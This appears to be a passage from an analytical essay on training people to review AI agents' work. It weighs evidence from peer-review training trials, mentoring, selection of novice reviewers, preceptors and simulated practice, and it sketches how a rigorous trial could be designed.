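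The same paper describes a trial in law, which is a little closer to reviewing because students had to apply rules to unfamiliar cases. Among the 111 students analysed, those who used AI Cosmos improved by 22.8 points out of 100, compared with 15.7 for those who used an ordinary chatbot (p = 0.018). In a retest of 18 people from each group four weeks later, the gap had shrunk to about 4 points and was no longer statistically significant. Everyone in both trials learned with AI, so neither shows whether AI teaching is better than learning without AI.

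### Short courses for scientific reviewers

Scientific journals have been testing their reviewers for decades. Reviewing a research paper resembles checking some of what agents produce, because the reviewer had no part in the data, methods or conclusions, and the worst fault may be an omission. But a reviewer usually can't rerun a medical study, whereas a programmer can run an agent's code. Journal reviewers also advise an editor who has other opinions to consult, while the person who approves an agent's change may be the only one who checks it.

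Schroter, Black and colleagues ran the largest experiment with deliberately inserted errors, reported in *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (2008). They sent 607 reviewers for *The BMJ*, a medical journal, three test papers, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. After the first paper, some reviewers attended a workshop, some received a self-study package, and the rest had no training.

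Before any training, reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper. Across all the groups, they averaged 2.71 on the second paper and 3.0 on the third. Cochrane's *What are the benefits of training peer reviewers?*, a review of ten randomised trials, includes one trial of error detection, which appears to be this one. Trained reviewers in that trial found 3.25 of nine errors (36%), and untrained reviewers found 2.7 (30%). According to a summary by ASAPbio, a group that promotes reform of scientific publishing, the benefit had disappeared six months later.

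These reviewers had experience of medical research and still missed about two-thirds of the major errors, which is also a reason for caution about the second link. They may have noticed more errors than they listed, because a reviewer who has found two fatal flaws may reject the paper without listing the rest. Reviewers who rejected a paper did find more errors. But those who didn't reject it had no such reason to stop looking, and fewer than 40% of them noticed that patients were assigned to treatments in a biased way, the error that reviewers found most often.

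### Mentors and longer courses

A workshop may be too short. *Does mentoring new peer reviewers improve review quality?* (Houry, Green and Callaham, 2012) describes a trial that paired new reviewers at an emergency medicine journal with some of its best senior reviewers. Both reviewed each of the newcomer's first three manuscripts, and the newcomer was supposed to discuss each one with the mentor by email or phone.

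Editors gave the reviews of the 24 mentored newcomers an average of 3.5 out of 5, compared with 3.4 for 22 newcomers without mentors. The trial was small, but its results make a gain from mentoring of much more than half a point unlikely. The mentoring was also light. Newcomers contacted their mentors an average of 2.6 times over the three reviews, so many discussions may have been a single email. Houry and colleagues suspect that people need much more feedback, given while they still remember their reasoning.

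*Peerspectives*, a course for doctoral students in Berlin, lasted about 18 weeks and included 12 hours of lectures and 12 hours of workshops. In the workshops, groups of about four students reviewed papers that *The BMJ* was considering at the time, with an experienced editor as their mentor. *Effectiveness of the researcher-led “Peerspectives” peer review training course on review quality* (Rohmann, Wülk and colleagues, 2026) compared a review that each student wrote alone before the course with another written afterwards. Editors rated the reviews without knowing which came first, and the average rating rose from 3.47 to 3.83 out of 5. Of the 78 students, 46 improved, 18 stayed the same and 14 got worse.

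That result is more encouraging than the mentoring trial's, but there was no control group, and the students might have improved anyway during a semester of doctoral work. They still did worse than the journal's regular reviewers, with the editors giving their top mark to 6% of the students' reports and 30% of the regular reviewers' reports on the same papers. The students' confidence in their reviewing rose from 2.5 to 3.9 out of 5. Employers have reason to be wary of that increase, because a junior who feels ready may ask for help less often.

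### Choosing people who can already review

Selecting reviewers with a test may work better than training anyone who applies. In 2020, the organisers of ICML, a large machine-learning conference, needed more reviewers. In *A Novice-Reviewer Experiment to Address Scarcity of Qualified Reviewers in Large Conferences* (2020), Stelmakh, Shah and colleagues asked students and recent graduates, nearly all from five leading American universities, to review one paper each as a test. 134 people did so, and the researchers invited the best 52 to review for the conference. Only 12% of them would have met the conference's normal requirements for volunteers.

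The novices could ask a senior researcher questions, and they received examples of good practice and comments on their first drafts. Many of those drafts had criticised the authors instead of the paper. Senior members of the conference then rated reviews from 1 to 3 without knowing which ones novices had written. The novices averaged 2.26 and the regular reviewers 2.08. Even the more experienced regular reviewers, whom the organisers had picked themselves, averaged 2.11.

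The novices had several advantages. They reviewed three papers each, while the regular reviewers averaged 5.4, and the novices' papers matched their interests better. Their reviews were also about two-thirds longer, which may have impressed the raters even if the criticism was no better. Nobody planted errors in the papers, so the ratings don't show who would have caught more mistakes. And because every novice was both selected and mentored, the experiment can't separate the effect of selection from that of mentoring. Selection seems the more likely explanation, given how little mentoring alone achieved at the medical journal.

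These novice reviewers weren't new to research, since 77% had already published something. The experiment therefore shows that people can review well with little reviewing experience, but not that they can do so without research experience. *Problems with Peer Review Shine a Light on Gaps in Scientific Training* cites data showing that editors give higher ratings to reviews by people with a background in statistical or epidemiological analysis. Houry and colleagues, however, cite research in which academic rank and formal research training didn't predict good reviews. Knowing the methods a paper uses may matter more than seniority.

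The scheme took little work to run. Selection took one organiser two to four days, plus a few hours from the conference's chairs. Mentoring all 52 people took about half the work one senior member normally does to oversee about 20 papers. But the novices were an extra, fourth reviewer on each paper, so the conference never had to rely on them alone. Stelmakh and colleagues say such reviewers can add to the pool of experienced reviewers but not replace it.

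### Keeping some work for people

Other proposals would preserve practice instead of teaching reviewing as a separate subject. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that the systems that assign work should occasionally give people tasks that an agent could do more efficiently, to maintain their skills. For juniors, the system would track what each person can do and choose tasks slightly beyond that. An agent would help at first, for example by supplying a template, and do less as the junior improved. With the insurance function, the agent might first write everything except the daily charge calculation, later supply only the tests, and eventually leave the whole task to the junior.

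The mechanism is plausible because juniors would still run into errors and have to fix them. But somebody has to decide when to withdraw the help. Finished work is a poor guide to when a junior is ready, so the system would need regular checks of what the junior can do alone. All three groups of students in the AI Cosmos trial had a short version of staged withdrawal, so the trial doesn't show whether it helped.

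Reserving tasks for juniors mainly takes up the juniors' own time. Suppose a senior needs an hour to review a piece of work, whether a junior or an agent did it, and a junior needs eight hours to do what an agent does in minutes. Reserving one such task a week for each junior would use a fifth of their working time. The employer would pay for that time, but a competitor could then hire the junior, as Becker's argument about training implies. Employers have more reason to pay when the knowledge is specific to their own product, because it is worth less to other employers.

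### Preceptors

Mark Russinovich and Scott Hanselman, both of Microsoft, propose pairing junior developers with preceptors, senior developers who teach them on the job. A preceptor can explain why a change that passes its tests is still a bad idea, and can pass on unwritten rules that no course covers. Novices learn in a similar way in Ide's model.

The mentoring trial at the medical journal is the closest thing to a test, and it suggests that an occasional conversation won't do much. A serious version would take a lot of time. If each junior got three hours a week with a preceptor, a preceptor with four juniors would spend 12 hours a week teaching, or 30% of a 40-hour week. Companies would have to take that time from the people who already have the most to review.

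If juniors couldn't afford to cover part of the cost by taking lower pay, governments could subsidise preceptors on the grounds that the whole profession benefits, as many already do with apprenticeships. They would need some proof that the teaching took place, because a company could easily list a busy senior engineer as a preceptor and change nothing else.

### Simulated practice

In simulated practice, juniors would review realistic agent-written work containing known errors and then find out which errors they missed. In a few weeks, they could see mistakes that might otherwise take several years to come across. Nobody has measured how much reviewers learn from an hour of this practice compared with an hour of real work.

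Pădurean and colleagues' system shows that AI can produce simple cases automatically. But it identified bugs by running tests, so it could use only faults that somebody had written a test for. It could produce a case like the 365-day divisor only if someone who knows the contract first wrote a test for a leap year. Cases involving missing data or badly chosen research questions would be harder to generate, and experts would probably have to prepare them by hand.

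A case can be reused, unlike a preceptor's time. If an expert needs two days to prepare each case, 100 cases take 200 days. That is a lot of work for a company with ten juniors but very little for a profession with 10,000. An employer has little reason to pay for material that its competitors will also use, so universities, professional bodies or groups of employers are more likely to fund it. They would have to replace cases as agents' typical mistakes changed, and each company would still have to teach its own unwritten rules.

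Trainees can sometimes produce useful work while they practice. The *Peerspectives* groups sent *The BMJ* 76 reports that its editors used in their decisions. A software company could have juniors review some of the changes that a senior is also reviewing, and write down their findings before they see the senior's. The juniors would get prompt feedback, and they might occasionally catch something the senior had missed. This would take the juniors' time and a few minutes of the senior's. Nobody appears to have tested it with agents' work.

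### What a convincing trial would need

A trial could randomly assign new employees to four groups: ordinary work with agents, the same work with some tasks reserved for the employees to do themselves, a preceptor, or simulated practice. All the groups should work the same total hours, so that extra time can't explain any difference. Everyone would review agent-written work containing seeded errors, using the usual AI tools, at the start, after a year, and at least six months after the training ended. The last test is needed because the benefit of *The BMJ*'s training didn't last six months.

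The test should also include sound work, because training made *The BMJ*'s reviewers more likely to recommend rejection. Some errors should depend on conventions the training never mentioned, to show whether people learned to look things up or just memorised examples. Senior reviewers should take the same test, because juniors can improve a lot and still not be good enough to approve work alone.

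As a rough estimate from Cochrane's figures, a trial would need about 50 people in each group to have a good chance of detecting whether training helped juniors find one more error out of nine, if their scores varied as much as the medical reviewers' did. Detecting a gain as small as the one from *The BMJ*'s training would take about 160 in each group. Even the smaller trial would need 200 new employees, more than most companies hire in a year, so several employers would have to run it together.
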